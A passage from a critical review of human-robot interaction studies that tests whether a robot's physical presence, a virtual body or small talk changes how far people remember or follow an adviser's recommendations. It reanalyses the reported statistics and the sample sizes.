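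The evidence that the robot changed people's plans is much weaker. During the conversation, people said whether they intended to exercise, floss, eat salads, cut down on fatty food and read for pleasure in the following week. Intentions tended to be stronger with the robot in the room than on video, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.08), and neither was the overall test of the four conditions (p = 0.12). With groups this size, the two robot conditions had to differ by nearly half a standard deviation for the result to be significant, so the experiment could have missed a smaller effect.

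People also stated these intentions to the interviewer itself, so politeness may have led some to promise to floss. The snacks were a better test because people chose them after the conversation. The number of calories they ate from candy bars did not differ between conditions.

In 2008, Kiesler and the other three researchers published what appears to be the same experiment, but with a result more favourable to the robot: people ate less when it was in the room. Wright (2021), in *Anthropomorphic interactions with a robot and robot-like agent*, summarises that account and describes the same four conditions and the same instructions to participants. Both results could be correct if the researchers counted the snacks differently the second time, but an effect that depends on how they counted is weak evidence that the robot improved participants' diets.

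Wright also mentions that some people were disappointed to meet a software agent. The experimenter had told everyone that they would talk with "this robot", so the agent may have received lower ratings partly because people expected a robot.

People wrote less about their own bad behaviour to the robots than to the agents, which could matter for an adviser that needs honest answers about people's habits. Powers and colleagues suggest that people worried more about how a robot would judge them. But the share of people who admitted to any bad behaviour did not differ significantly, and the published statistics imply that the word counts cover only about 87 of the 113 participants.

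Participants said as few words to the robot on video as to the robot in the room. This is hard to reconcile with Li's conclusion that people treat robots and virtual agents alike when both are on a screen. The scores for sense of presence fit that conclusion better, since the robot on video scored about the same as the agent on the monitor, and only the robot in the room scored clearly higher.

### What people remembered

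During the conversation, the interviewer said that many people keep their minds active by doing crossword puzzles or some kind of maths, such as handling their finances, while others play games like chess or read for pleasure. The questionnaire later asked people to list the activities the interviewer had mentioned. Those who had met a screen character recalled 2.5 on average, compared with 2.0 for the robot on video and 1.4 for the robot in the room.

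The overall difference is significant (p = 0.01), but the more detailed statistics are inconsistent. An F-value compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. Four groups allow three independent comparisons, and the overall F-value is roughly the average of the F-values for those comparisons. The overall value was 3.8, so the three should add up to about 11.4. But the paper reports 7.5 for agents against robots and 10.3 for the robot on video against the robot in the room, and these two alone add up to 17.8.

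Recalculating from the averages gives about 8 for agents against robots, close to the printed value. The comparison between the two robot conditions gives only about 3.4 (p ≈ 0.07), rather than the printed 10.3. Comparing the robot in the room with all three other conditions would give roughly 10.3, and the researchers made that comparison elsewhere in the paper, for lifelikeness. There is therefore fairly good evidence that people recalled less from a robot than from an agent, but weaker evidence that a robot's presence in the room lowers recall.

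Powers and colleagues suggest that people were too entertained by the robot in the room to process its words deeply. This would resemble the effect of GRETA's face, which made people remember less. However, people reported about the same mental effort in every condition, which is evidence against the idea that the robot made listening harder. They may have been distracted without noticing.

Research on how people behave around others suggests another explanation. Having someone else present arouses people, which can speed up their responses but also distract them and make them less accurate. People who feel judged may also plan their next answer instead of listening. This would explain why participants disclosed less to the robots and remembered less, although the researchers did not test whether the same people did both.

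The groups did not differ on multiple-choice questions about what the interviewer had said. Recognising the right answer is easier than producing it, so people who met the robot may have taken in the information but found it harder to recall. Or the questions may have been too easy to reveal a difference. Readers cannot check this because the paper does not report the scores.

### One question, synthetic speech and typed replies

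The recall result comes from one question, and the largest gap between conditions is about one activity. Someone who listened carefully to everything else but missed the sentence about chess would have scored badly. The question also tests only retention, not transfer.

A more serious problem is that some participants had trouble understanding the synthetic voice. The interviewer's words never appeared on the screen, so they had no other way to get the information. The researchers had asked for native English speakers, but a few participants were not fluent, especially among those who met the robot in the room. This alone could have lowered that group's recall.

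To account for the difference in fluency, the researchers adjusted the results for how strongly people agreed that they could understand the robot. A single rating probably can't correct for the whole difference. If the robot's body distracted people from its words, they would have rated its speech as harder to understand, so the adjustment would also have hidden part of the distraction. Repeating the analysis without the people who were not fluent would have been a useful check.

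Participants typed their replies, which makes the results harder to apply to spoken conversation. Powers and colleagues chose typing because they wanted full sentences and an accurate record, which speech recognition could not give them. But people had to look at the keyboard, and their text appeared on a monitor below the robot's head or its image, so they probably looked at the face less than they would have in a spoken conversation. Typing may therefore have weakened the effects of the body, or it may have made any distraction worse by giving people a second task.

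Typing also makes it harder to interpret how long the conversations lasted. The researchers treated the extra minute or so that people spent with the robots as a sign of engagement. People wrote less about their bad behaviour to the robots, so writing about it doesn't explain the extra time. They may have been enjoying themselves, or they may have needed longer to work out what the robot had said.

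Like the colour experiment, the interview also had no group that heard a voice alone, and it had no text group either.

### Physical presence in other experiments

Reviews of the wider evidence favour robots more than the health interview does. Deng and colleagues classified 63.1% of the 65 studies they reviewed as wholly positive for physical embodiment and 15.4% as mostly positive. Another 15.4% found no difference, and about 6% favoured the alternative. People's perceptions of the adviser improved in 43 of the 57 studies that measured them.

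For task performance, the review lists 37 positive results, 12 neutral ones and 3 negative ones. These add up to 52 studies, which matches the printed 71.15% share of positive results, but the text gives the total as 57. The category includes how quickly people responded, how many moves they needed to solve a puzzle and how often they complied with a request, so a high share of positive results doesn't mean that robots usually help people understand or remember advice. Li's survey likewise found better user performance with a robot in the room than with one on video, but this doesn't necessarily mean better understanding or memory either.

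Counting positive studies can also make an effect look more reliable than it is. Of the 65 studies, 24 had fewer than 30 participants. With 30 people split into two equal groups, a difference must be at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation to be statistically significant, so small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it. If researchers or journals leave disappointing results unpublished, the share of positive studies will be too high.

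In the experiment where people moved books with a humanoid robot, some of the robot's requests were ordinary, such as moving a stack from one shelf to another, but it also asked people to put books in the trash. Deng and colleagues report that people complied with the unusual requests more often when the robot was physically present than when they saw it on a screen. They also kept a greater distance from the physically present robot. In both conditions, people readily greeted the robot and cooperated on ordinary tasks.

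One explanation is that almost everyone will move books between shelves when asked, so the robot's presence can make little difference. Throwing books away gives people a reason to hesitate, and refusing may feel more awkward when the robot is standing there. The robot's gestures were also easier to interpret in person than on a flat screen, but that probably isn't the explanation, because the result was the same when the researchers added three-dimensional information to the video.

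The experimenters treated the unusual request as a test of trust, but people could equally have complied out of embarrassment or because they believed the researchers must have planned the request. Throwing the books away also differs from following health advice, because people did it while the robot was in front of them, whereas they would have to floss at home the following week. A robot's presence might prompt an immediate action but do little for a habit. That would fit both experiments, although neither tested it directly.

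*Responsible Personalisation* cites healthcare research in which people followed a robot's instructions more than a tablet's, and trusted the robot more. But a robot and a tablet differ in much more than physical presence.

### Product advertisements in a grocery shop

Most of this evidence comes from quiet laboratories, but Mizuho, Okafuji and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple-agent promotion in a grocery store*, compared a robot with a video of the same robot, which they call a virtual agent, in an Osaka shop during business hours. The robot was 28 cm tall and appeared at a similar size on the screen, and both conditions used the same kind of loudspeaker.

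The researchers recruited 56 people and asked them to shop as usual, but to stop at two places marked on a map. At the first, the robot or a video of it advertised fruit jelly for about 40 seconds, and at the second it advertised freeze-dried food. Each advertisement contained eight pieces of information, such as the maker's name and the taste. After people left the shop, the researchers gave them an unannounced test, with ten minutes to write down everything they could remember.

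The researchers expected better recall with the physical robot because they thought it would have more social presence, but they found no significant difference in recall (p = 0.512) or social presence. They also expected that using two different-looking robots instead of the same one twice would help memory, but this made no significant difference either. They suggest that the music, the other customers and the colourful goods masked any effect of the robot's presence.

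This result is weak evidence that presence has no effect on memory. Mizuho and colleagues planned the sample to detect only a large effect, and could analyse just 50 people. In the health interview, recall differed by about 0.4 standard deviations between the robot on video and the robot in the room. A study the size of the one in the shop would detect a difference that large only about one time in three. Average recall in the shop was also slightly higher with the video, as in the health interview.

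Among people who met the physical robot, those who felt more social presence remembered more, with a correlation of 0.47, compared with only 0.04 among those who saw the video. The researchers infer that making a robot seem more present might improve recall. But the two correlations don't differ significantly (p is about 0.13), and close listening could explain the link, since people who listened closely would remember more and might also come away with a stronger impression of the robot.

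In an ordinary shop, an adviser also has to get people to stop. Even with a map and instructions to stop at the robot or the screen, six participants did not, three in the robot condition and three in the video condition. The researchers saw this on video recordings and excluded the six from the analysis.

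## Ranking survival items after talking with a text, voice or robot partner

Most real advisers argue their case, unlike the rabbit robot with its colour names. Researchers often use the desert survival problem, a team-building exercise published in 1974, to measure how much arguments influence people. Participants imagine that their plane has crashed in a desert and rank items such as water, a mirror and a pistol by how much each would help them survive. They then discuss the list with a partner and rank the items again.

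The partner defends a ranking that the researchers chose beforehand, usually one based on expert opinion. The experts' order is not obvious, so a good argument can change people's minds. One version puts a mirror first, because people can use it to signal to rescuers, then an overcoat, and water only third. The partner never changes its ranking, so any move towards agreement reflects its influence on the person and not a compromise.

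### Counting the pairs in the wrong order

Kendall's tau distance measures how much two rankings disagree by counting the pairs of items that they put in opposite orders.

Suppose the adviser ranks four items A B C D, and a person starts with B A D C. Four items make six pairs, and the two rankings differ on two of them (A and B, C and D), so the disagreement is 2/6. If the person changes to A B D C after the conversation, the rankings differ only on C and D, and the disagreement falls to 1/6.

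influence = disagreement before − disagreement after = 2/6 − 1/6 = 1/6.

A list of n items has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a list of ten has 45. A negative result means the person moved away from the adviser's ranking.

People who already agree with the adviser can't shift much on this measure. The person in the example could have shifted by at most 2/6, while someone who began with D C B A could have shifted by 6/6. People may also move closer to the experts' ranking just by thinking about the list for longer. This would exaggerate every adviser's influence, but it shouldn't favour one form of adviser over another.

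### Five computers and a human partner

Bengtsson, Burgoon and colleagues (1999) used the desert task to test whether humanlike features make a computer a better partner. In their pilot study, reported in *The impact of anthropomorphic interfaces on influence understanding, and credibility*, 70 people each talked with a human partner or with one of five computer partners, some more humanlike than others.

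People judged the human partner most favourably, and those who judged their partner favourably also reached greater understanding. But the computers, especially the least humanlike one, influenced people's rankings more than the human did.

The 70 people were split among six partners, so each group had only about 12 members. Two groups of that size must differ by about 0.85 standard deviations for the result to be statistically significant, so the order of the five computers is uncertain. The human partner also differed from the computers in more than having a body, because a person may soften an argument or give ground when someone objects, and a program does not.

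A second article from the group, *Testing the Interactivity Model* (Burgoon, Bonito and colleagues, 1999), seems to point the other way. It reports two studies in which interfaces that made people feel more involved also made their partners seem more credible and attractive. Partners who seemed more credible and attractive had more influence, and people made better decisions with them.

Both findings can be true. Within a group, people who find their partner credible may follow its advice more, even if the group with the most credible partner isn't the one that changes its rankings the most. Persuasion could also raise credibility, since people who have been persuaded by an argument have a reason to call its source credible. The researchers published another article on credibility, understanding and influence in 2000.

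### A robot that argues with people

Takayama, Groom and Nass (2009) compared a robot with a disembodied voice in the desert task. According to the summary in *Listen to My Body* (Artstein, Traum and colleagues, 2017), people liked the robot more than the voice when it agreed with them and less when it disagreed, but the two did not differ in influence.

A body may therefore strengthen both good and bad reactions to an adviser. This is a drawback for persuasion, because an adviser can change someone's mind only by disagreeing, and people liked the robot less than the voice when the adviser disagreed with them.

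*MeBot* (Adalgeirsson and Breazeal, 2010) used a version of the same task to test whether a robot's movements matter. The adviser was a person in a private office who spoke through a telepresence robot, which stood on a table and displayed her face. For some participants, the robot copied her head movements and let her gesture with its arms, while for the others it stayed still.

Participants chose one item from each of six pairs, such as a compass or a mirror, and a knife or a gun, rather than ranking a list. The operator had arguments for and against every item. She agreed with each participant about the same two pairs and argued against their choice in the other four, whichever item they had chosen. Someone who chose the compass, for example, heard the case for the mirror. The number of choices that people changed therefore measures her influence whether or not her advice was good.

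The researchers kept the operator from knowing which version of the robot she was using. They moved its camera from the head to the base, so her view would not shift when the head turned, and added noise to her audio to cover the sound of the motors.

People who met the moving robot changed an average of 1.70 of the four disputed choices (42%), and those who met the still one changed 1.84 (46%; p = 0.637). But on seven-point scales, people who met the moving robot reported better cooperation with its operator (5.87 against 4.98), more engagement (5.50 against 4.70) and more enjoyment of the conversation (6.26 against 5.47).

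Trust was nearly the same in both groups (5.61 with the moving robot and 5.63 with the still one), although Artstein and colleagues' summary of this experiment lists trust among the improvements. Adalgeirsson and Breazeal noticed that most people picked the most favourable answers about trust. They suspect that participants did not want to rate the operator badly after a friendly conversation, which would have left the scale little room to show a difference.

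### Niki and Julie

Artstein and colleagues, at the University of Southern California, ran a larger set of conversations with each of their 40 participants, who were aged 24 to 70. Every participant met two advisers. Niki was a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and had a childlike manner. Julie was a virtual woman, but in the ranking tasks people only heard her voice and saw a still picture of her on a screen. A hidden operator chose what each adviser said from a shared set of prepared lines.

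The two advisers used the same words, but only one had a body, and they also differed in voice, apparent age and sex. The researchers accepted these other differences because they wanted to compare two kinds of agent that people commonly use, not to isolate the effect of a body.

Each person had four conversations. In the first, they discussed a survival task, set either in the desert or on the moon, with one of the advisers. The other adviser then held an ice-breaker chat, asking seven open questions about topics such as music and travel and telling short stories about itself. In the third conversation, that same adviser discussed the second survival task with them. In the last, both advisers discussed which works of art to save from a burning museum, each defending a different ranking.

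People moved towards the advisers' rankings in all three tasks. The reported statistics imply that the average shift was 1.9 times the standard deviation of individual shifts in the desert task, 1.4 times in the moon task and 0.9 times in the museum task. No group ranked the items twice without a conversation, so part of the movement in the survival tasks may have come from people reconsidering on their own.

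They are a less likely explanation for the museum results, because there was no expert answer for people to discover. Some of the advisers' reasons were also purely personal. *The Niki and Julie Corpus* (Artstein, Boberg and colleagues, 2018) includes a conversation in which Julie wants to save a painting of flowers because it would look good in her office.

Participants' initial rankings were further from the advisers' ranking in the desert task than in the other two, so they had more room to move toward it. To compare the robot with the voice fairly, the researchers divided each person's shift by the average shift for that task. They found no significant difference in influence between the robot and the voice.

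People felt more rapport with the robot, by about 0.6 standard deviations when each person served as their own comparison. Three-quarters said they would rather talk to Niki again. People also trusted Niki more and considered it more persuasive, but there was no sign in their rankings that it was. Rapport was not correlated with influence either, much as trust was unrelated to persuasion in Parmar and colleagues' study of the health counsellor.

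Niki's body could have made it more persuasive while its voice made it less so, and the two effects might have cancelled out. Some participants found the robot hard to understand, and in one of the printed conversations a participant asks it twice to repeat its opening argument about the mirror. Comparing the robot with a loudspeaker that used the same voice would have tested this explanation.

### Did the ice-breaker help?

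In the survival tasks, the adviser that had held the ice-breaker had significantly more influence than the other one (p < 0.006). But it always came second, after people had already ranked one list and heard a machine's arguments about it, and this practice might have made them more willing to change their answers.

The museum task avoids most of this problem because both advisers took part in the same conversation, and only one of them had chatted with the participant beforehand. The ice-breaker had no significant effect in this task. It also didn't raise rapport overall, so any gain in persuasiveness probably didn't come from people feeling closer to the adviser.

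In a later experiment, the same laboratory assigned the ice-breaker at random. *Culture, Errors, and Rapport-building Dialogue in Social Agents* (Lucas, Boberg and colleagues, 2018) analyses data from 198 people in the United States and Japan who discussed the moon task and then the museum task with a Nao robot. Between the tasks, some people had the ice-breaker with the robot, while the rest answered the same personal questions from a recorded voice that did not respond to their answers. The robot then made mistakes in the museum conversation with half of the participants, such as ignoring a question or answering a different one.

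The robot's mistakes reduced its influence on Americans only after an ice-breaker, and on Japanese participants only without one. The ice-breaker had perhaps led the Americans to expect a competent partner. This pattern narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059) and needs another test, but it suggests that the value of small talk, which other researchers have studied in counselling, depends on what the adviser does next.

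### A small assistant among the survival items

Niki and Julie differed in voice as well as body. In *Reducing Cognitive Load and Improving Warfighter Problem Solving With Intelligent Virtual Assistants*, de Melo, Kim and colleagues (2020) kept the voice the same. Their 34 participants wore augmented-reality headsets, which add computer images to the wearer's view of the room, and ranked 15 desert survival items by moving markers on a table.

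Each participant did the task three times: alone, with a voice-only assistant, and with an assistant that looked like a miniature woman standing on the table. The order varied between participants. The miniature woman walked to the item she was discussing, pointed at it and smiled. Both assistants worked out which move would most improve the participant's ranking, and gave at most ten suggestions. They thanked participants who followed a suggestion.

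The researchers scored each ranking by adding up how many places each item was from its best position. In the four-item example, B A D C would score 4 and A B D C would score 2. Because the assistants' advice always pointed towards the best ranking, a better score is also a sign of influence. The table gives the averages, and lower scores are better in the first row.

| | No assistant | Voice only | Voice and body |
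|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the best ranking | 62.7 | 50.9 | 52.3 |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 23.7 | 29.4 | 25.9 |
| Frustration (0–100) | 7.2 | 16.6 | 18.5 |
| Social presence (1–7) | – | 3.6 | 4.6 |

A random order of 15 items would score about 75 on average, so people working alone did only slightly better than chance. Both assistants improved people's rankings significantly, by 10 to 12 points, but the miniature woman, who stood right beside the items, helped no more than the voice alone. This is surprising if an adviser gains influence by sharing a space with the objects under discussion, as Shinozawa and Yamato proposed.

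People reported a lower workload with the miniature woman than with the voice alone (p = 0.026), but their rankings were no better. The lower workload is the opposite of what the distraction account predicts. Her pointing may have saved people from searching the table for the item she meant. GRETA's face couldn't help in this way because its viewers had nothing to find.

Participants ranked the same list three times, and their average scores improved from 63.4 in the first round to 48.2 in the third, partly because they could remember earlier advice. Varying the order of the conditions spread this improvement evenly across them, but it could still make a small difference between the assistants harder to detect. One participant also complained that the assistant kept repeating advice they had already decided to ignore.

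### No effect, or too few participants?

None of these experiments found that a robot or a visible body increased influence, but some leave room for a larger effect than others do.

The published averages imply that 19 people talked with the still telepresence robot and 23 with the moving one. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of movement, meaning the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.77 fewer changed choices to 0.48 more. The standard deviation was close to one choice, so the experiment rules out a gain of much more than half a standard deviation.

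The experiment can't rule out a gain of a third of a standard deviation, the average effect Yee and colleagues found for adding a face to an interface. An experiment this size would detect such an effect less than one time in five. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 140 people in each group.

Each of the 40 participants in Artstein and colleagues' experiment met both advisers, which made the experiment more sensitive than its size suggests. If the robot's advantage in influence had been as large as its advantage in rapport, the researchers would almost certainly have found it, but they would probably have missed an advantage half that size. They don't report how large the difference in influence was or which adviser it favoured, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval.

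The augmented-reality experiment gives the narrowest range for the effect of adding a body, from 7 points worse to 4 points better, based on a rough calculation from its statistics. The voice alone improved people's rankings by about 12 points, so most of the assistants' benefit must have come from what they said.

The same participants did react to the body in their ratings, which small samples don't explain either. With the telepresence robot, movement raised ratings of cooperation by about 0.9 standard deviations, but its estimated effect on influence was slightly below zero. That gap is probably too large to be chance. In this task, a body likely adds less to influence than to people's enjoyment of the conversation.

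The advisers gave reasons in this task, which may explain why the result differs from that of the colour experiment, where the robot did influence choices about the printed plates. The elaboration likelihood model would predict this difference, because a colour name came with no argument, while the case for the mirror is easy to follow and remember. The two tasks differ in other ways, and nobody has compared them directly.

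Changing the arguments did change the rankings in another experiment with the museum task, which the corpus paper by Artstein and colleagues describes. In that experiment, 121 people talked with Julie alone. She told some of them to save a cat statue last because it was made of tough metal and might survive the fire, and others to save it last because she hated cats. Informational arguments like the one about the metal had more influence, especially among people who believed that Julie was a program acting on its own.

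## Exercise counselling and restaurant advice, where small talk and wording change the result

In the ranking tasks, different arguments changed people's answers, but adding a body made no detectable difference. A body might still help with some kinds of talk and not others, which researchers can find out only by varying both the body and the talk. *Persuading Users through Counseling Dialogue with a Conversational Agent* (Schulman and Bickmore, 2009) did this with counselling about exercise, a topic that matters more to most people than the imaginary plane crash in the ranking tasks.

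### Exercise advice with and without small talk

An adviser called Elizabeth talked to 47 people, aged 19 to 66, about reasons to exercise. The researchers randomly assigned each person either to meet an animated woman who spoke aloud or to read almost exactly the same words on a screen. They also randomly assigned whether the introduction included small talk.

The plain introduction took four turns, while the one with small talk took about twenty. In the longer one, Elizabeth asked people how they were and whether they were students, and told them she was "only a couple of years old". The researchers expected the small talk to make her more persuasive, because people are more likely to agree to a stranger's request for charity after a friendly chat.

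In the main conversation, which lasted about thirty turns, Elizabeth argued that exercise reduces stress and improves mood, and that it doesn't have to be complicated or take much time. Before and after this conversation, people ranked ten statements, such as "Regular exercise would improve my health", by how important each was to their decision about exercising. They did this on a separate computer so that they wouldn't feel Elizabeth was asking the questions. This should have reduced the kind of politeness that people showed towards the desktop computer in the 1994 experiment.

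Each statement scored from ten points for first place down to one for last. The attitude score is the average for the seven statements Elizabeth discussed, with points reversed for the three she argued against. It can range from about 2.3 to 8.7.

The table gives each group's average attitude score, followed by its ratings on seven-point scales. People rated the argument on qualities such as wisdom and effectiveness, and the message on qualities such as how interesting and well supported it was.

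| | Before | After | Change | Rating of argument | Rating of message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, no small talk | 6.52 | 6.92 | +0.41 | 6.44 | 5.54 |
| Text, small talk | 6.79 | 6.99 | +0.20 | 5.99 | 4.23 |
| Animated, no small talk | 6.38 | 7.21 | +0.83 | 5.87 | 4.91 |
| Animated, small talk | 6.31 | 6.27 | −0.03 | 6.56 | 5.26 |

Overall, attitudes moved towards Elizabeth's view (p = 0.004), but small talk significantly reduced the change (p = 0.03). The average move was about 0.6 points without small talk and 0.1 with it. Both groups started with almost the same score, so the small talk had not already persuaded people before the first ranking.

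The score may miss some of the persuasion because one of the reversed statements is "Exercise is important even if it is time-consuming". Someone Elizabeth convinced that exercise is worth the effort might rank this statement higher, which would lower their score.

### How the effect of the body varied with the small talk

The animated version of Elizabeth changed attitudes by 0.42 points more than text when there was no small talk, and by 0.23 points less when there was. If these figures are accurate, whether a body makes her more persuasive depends on whether she makes small talk, so the average effect of about 0.1 points in the body's favour doesn't describe either conversation.

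The interaction, meaning the difference between the two effects, is 0.65 points. Schulman and Bickmore found no significant interaction for attitudes, but their four groups had only 9 to 13 members each. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard deviations, runs from −0.3 to 1.6. This range includes zero, so the body may have had the same effect with both scripts. An experiment would need about 190 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.65 points.

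The overall effect of the body is also uncertain. The interval runs from about 0.5 standard deviations in favour of text to 0.7 in favour of the animated version, so the experiment doesn't rule out the modest benefit that Yee and colleagues found for adding a face. The comparison involves more than a face, because people using the animated version heard Elizabeth and answered aloud, while the others read her words and tapped their replies on a touchscreen.

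The ratings give stronger evidence that the effect of small talk depends on whether the adviser is animated or text. Small talk improved people's opinion of the argument when the animated Elizabeth used it, and lowered their opinion when the text version did (p = 0.01). Opinions of the message followed a similar pattern (p = 0.017). The researchers suggest that gestures and facial expressions matter more in social conversation, or that people find small talk appropriate from a humanlike figure but odd from a page of text.

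### Liking the conversation without being moved by it

The people who met the animated Elizabeth and had small talk rated her argument highest, at 6.56 out of 7, but they were the only group whose attitudes did not shift towards her view. People who felt a stronger bond with Elizabeth thought more highly of her, her argument and her message, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.50. But attitude change had a correlation of −0.14 with this bond and −0.15 with people's opinion of the argument. Neither differs significantly from zero, and with 47 people, a positive correlation above about 0.15 is unlikely in either case. Trust was also unrelated to persuasion in the later study of the health counsellor.

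It is less clear why small talk reduced the change in attitudes. Schulman and Bickmore suggest that people think carefully about a subject as personal as exercise, so engaging them in conversation can backfire. In interviews afterwards, many participants said they had relied on their own experience or on what motivated them. But everyone had the same thirty-turn conversation about exercise, so this suggestion doesn't explain why people who also had small talk changed their attitudes less.

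People may also have taken Elizabeth's friendliness for a sales technique. *Humans Vs. Service Robots as Social Actors in Persuasion Settings* reports five experiments on robot salesclerks and concludes that humanlike ones seem less sincere when they are trying to persuade. Elizabeth's ratings don't fit this explanation well. People rated her on qualities including honesty and trustworthiness, and in both versions her average was slightly higher with small talk than without it. People may instead have been tired or less attentive after sixteen extra turns. A quiz on the content could have helped to show whether they were.

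### An estate agent on a screen or on the phone

An earlier experiment, reported in *Social Dialogue with Embodied Conversational Agents* (Bickmore and Cassell, 2005), compared a body with a voice alone, which makes the effect of the body easier to isolate. In it, 58 people played the part of someone looking for an apartment in Boston. Their adviser was Rea, a virtual estate agent developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Everyone saw the apartments on a wall-sized screen. Some people also saw a life-size Rea in front of them, while the others talked to her on an ordinary telephone.

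A hidden operator controlled Rea, using one script with small talk and one without. The small talk was meant to prepare people for sensitive questions. For example, Rea might say that Boston had become more expensive before asking how much the person could afford.

People liked Rea more on the phone than when they could see her. On the phone, they also felt closer to her and considered her warmer and better informed. When she kept to business, they found the conversation more fun and less tedious if they could see her, but they preferred the phone when she made small talk.

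People's opinions of the exercise advice showed nearly the opposite pattern, with small talk suiting the version with a body. One possible reason is that the version without a body was a voice in one experiment and text in the other, and a voice can make small talk sound friendly. Rea's body may also have been the problem, because it often looked away before speaking and smiled only at set points in the conversation. One participant complained that Rea would pause and then just say "OK" or "Yes". As with GRETA's expressions, a body may do more harm than good when its behaviour doesn't fit the words.

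Extroverts trusted the visible Rea more when she made small talk, while introverts trusted her most when she was visible and made none. On the phone, small talk made essentially no difference to either group's trust.

Bickmore and Cassell had concluded that small talk builds extroverts' trust. They now suspected that people were responding to a personality like their own. A character that looks away and avoids small talk seems introverted, so introverts would trust it and extroverts wouldn't.

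The trust result is weak evidence for this explanation. The interaction between medium, small talk and personality narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p < 0.06), and dividing 58 people by all three leaves about seven in each group. The researchers also divided people by how often they took the initiative in the conversation. With four factors, each analysis tests 15 effects, and the chapter lists about 26 measures, which makes about 390 tests. About 20 would be significant by chance even if nothing had an effect.

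Rea also had a chance to influence what people were willing to pay. She offered them an apartment at 50% more than they said they could afford and told them the price was negotiable. The researchers then calculated how far each person's offer had moved from the amount they said they could afford towards the asking price, a measure similar to the weight of advice.

Extroverts tended to offer more to the visible Rea, and introverts more on the phone (p < 0.08). Trust did not seem to explain this, because extroverts' trust in the visible Rea depended on small talk, but their offers did not follow that pattern. However, the money was imaginary and the apartments were cartoons, so people may have given the price little thought.

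### Restaurant and hotel recommendations

The wording of a single sentence in the advice may also determine whether a body helps. Herse, Vitale and colleagues (2018), in *Bon Appetit! Robot Persuasion for Food Recommendation*, had people imagine that a human, a robot or an information kiosk was recommending one of two restaurants. According to a summary in *Influencing Health Decisions using Robot Counseling, Mobility, and Gesture*, the recommendation described either the restaurant's atmosphere or its staff, and the type of adviser significantly affected persuasion with only one of these sentences.

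Herse and colleagues conclude that humanlike features may make a recommendation more persuasive, but that how much depends on its content. One possible reason is that people consider whether the adviser could know that a claim is true. A person may have enjoyed a restaurant's atmosphere or met its staff, while a kiosk can only repeat what someone entered into it. A useful test would add a sentence about opening hours, which a kiosk can provide as reliably as a person can. If this explanation is right, the human and the robot should have little or no advantage over the kiosk for that sentence.

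The participants only imagined their adviser, so their answers reflect what they expect of robots, not how they respond to one. The experiment used just two sentences, so it is hard to know whether the subject of the sentence or some detail of its wording mattered. As with the colour experiment, the two effects may not differ significantly from each other.

In a second restaurant experiment, *Do You Trust Me, Blindly?* (2018), Herse and colleagues made the decision somewhat risky and had the system recommend an option that was not the best. They assessed trust through people's decisions and ratings of the system's credibility. The adviser's body made no difference, but people trusted the system more when it asked for their preferences and explained its recommendation. These features would be useful in a good adviser, but here they increased trust in one that gave poor advice.

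Abdi, Tojib and colleagues (2022) tested a different aspect of wording in *A study on the influence of service robots' level of anthropomorphism*. In three online studies, people asked a simulated hotel concierge about sights to visit, and in two of them the concierge used either emotive or informative language. Participants clearly noticed the difference, but it did not significantly affect how likely they said they were to follow the advice. It also did not change the effect of the concierge's appearance.

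The robot's appearance had mixed effects. In the first study, people said they were more likely to follow advice from a very humanlike robot than from Pepper, a widely used humanoid robot with a simpler face (5.97 against 5.19 on a seven-point scale, p = 0.02, 62 people). When the researchers repeated the comparison with 122 people, the difference shrank to 0.11 points and was no longer significant.

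The remaining study compared the humanlike robot with a tablet that presented the same information, as either text or speech. The 168 participants were more willing to follow the robot (5.95 against 5.48), and this advantage did not depend significantly on whether they read or heard the advice. All the robots were animations on participants' own screens, so these studies support a benefit from a humanlike appearance but not from physical presence. They also measured only what people said they would do, and the sights were fictional.

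### Pepper recommends dietary supplements

A physical Pepper gave the advice in an experiment at National Chengchi University in Taiwan, which Yang (2026) describes in *Persuasive Design in Social Robot-Based Dietary Supplement Recommendation*. Sixty students each received two recommendations. Yang varied three features:

- **Framing.** Pepper emphasised either the benefits of taking a supplement or the possible losses from going without it. Each student experienced both.
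- **Transparency.** Pepper explained the reasons for its recommendation in more or less detail.
- **Humanlikeness.** Pepper behaved in a more or less humanlike way.

None of these features significantly affected how good people thought the recommendations were, and the interactions Yang had predicted between pairs of features did not appear. The more humanlike Pepper seemed more human and extroverted, but as with Elizabeth, a better impression of the adviser did not make the advice more effective.

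The results for transparency and framing are harder to interpret. Students who received detailed explanations did not find Pepper significantly more transparent than those who received brief ones, so the experiment couldn't properly test whether transparency matters. One reason may be that students given brief explanations could get the missing details by asking follow-up questions and comparing products. Students noticed the warnings about losses more, but often took them for general health reminders.

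People who found the recommendations easier to understand also rated them better, and those who rated them better were more willing to buy. In interviews, students said they considered whether the product met the need, whether the reasons were clear, and practical matters such as safety and convenience. These links don't establish that clearer explanations would increase sales, because people who already like a product may also find the case for it clearer. The study also measured ease of understanding only through participants' ratings.

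Yang used Pepper in every condition, so the experiment can't show whether a tablet would have done as well. *Effects of Communication Channels on Explainable Food Recommendation Systems* (Koçyiğit, Buzcu and colleagues, 2026) compared a tablet alone with a robot that spoke while a tablet displayed the details. In both conditions, the program recommended recipes and gave reasons for them.

The reported acceptance rates were 95% with the tablet and 68% with the robot. These match 21 of 22 people in the tablet group and 17 of 25 in the robot group, so they are probably the shares of people who accepted a recipe by the end.

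Something other than the robot's body may explain its lower acceptance. Some users found its slow responses frustrating, and people in the robot group gave less than half as much feedback as those with only the tablet (6.52 pieces against 14.72). The program used this feedback to choose the next recipe, so the tablet users probably got recommendations that suited them better.

### Building trust and pointing at food

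*Influencing Health Decisions* describes an experiment that separates friendly conversation from a physical gesture. Twenty-three people assembled lunches for imaginary college students in a mock cafeteria. For some of them, the robot Pepper first held a counselling session with small talk, nutritional guidelines and questions about their own diet. It did not speak to the others. While people prepared the lunches, Pepper sometimes drove up to the shelves and silently pointed at a healthy item.

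The counselling session increased people's reported trust in Pepper but had no significant effect on the food they chose, while the pointing led to healthier lunches. The experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from the counselling, because two groups of 11 or 12 people had to differ by nearly 0.9 standard deviations for a significant result. The test of pointing was more sensitive because each person made some lunches with it and some without it.

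Pepper recommended a specific item by pointing at it while people were choosing, and repeated the gesture up to twice if they ignored it. A light above the shelf could have marked the same item, and comparing the two would show whether a robot's body was necessary or a signal in the right place was enough.

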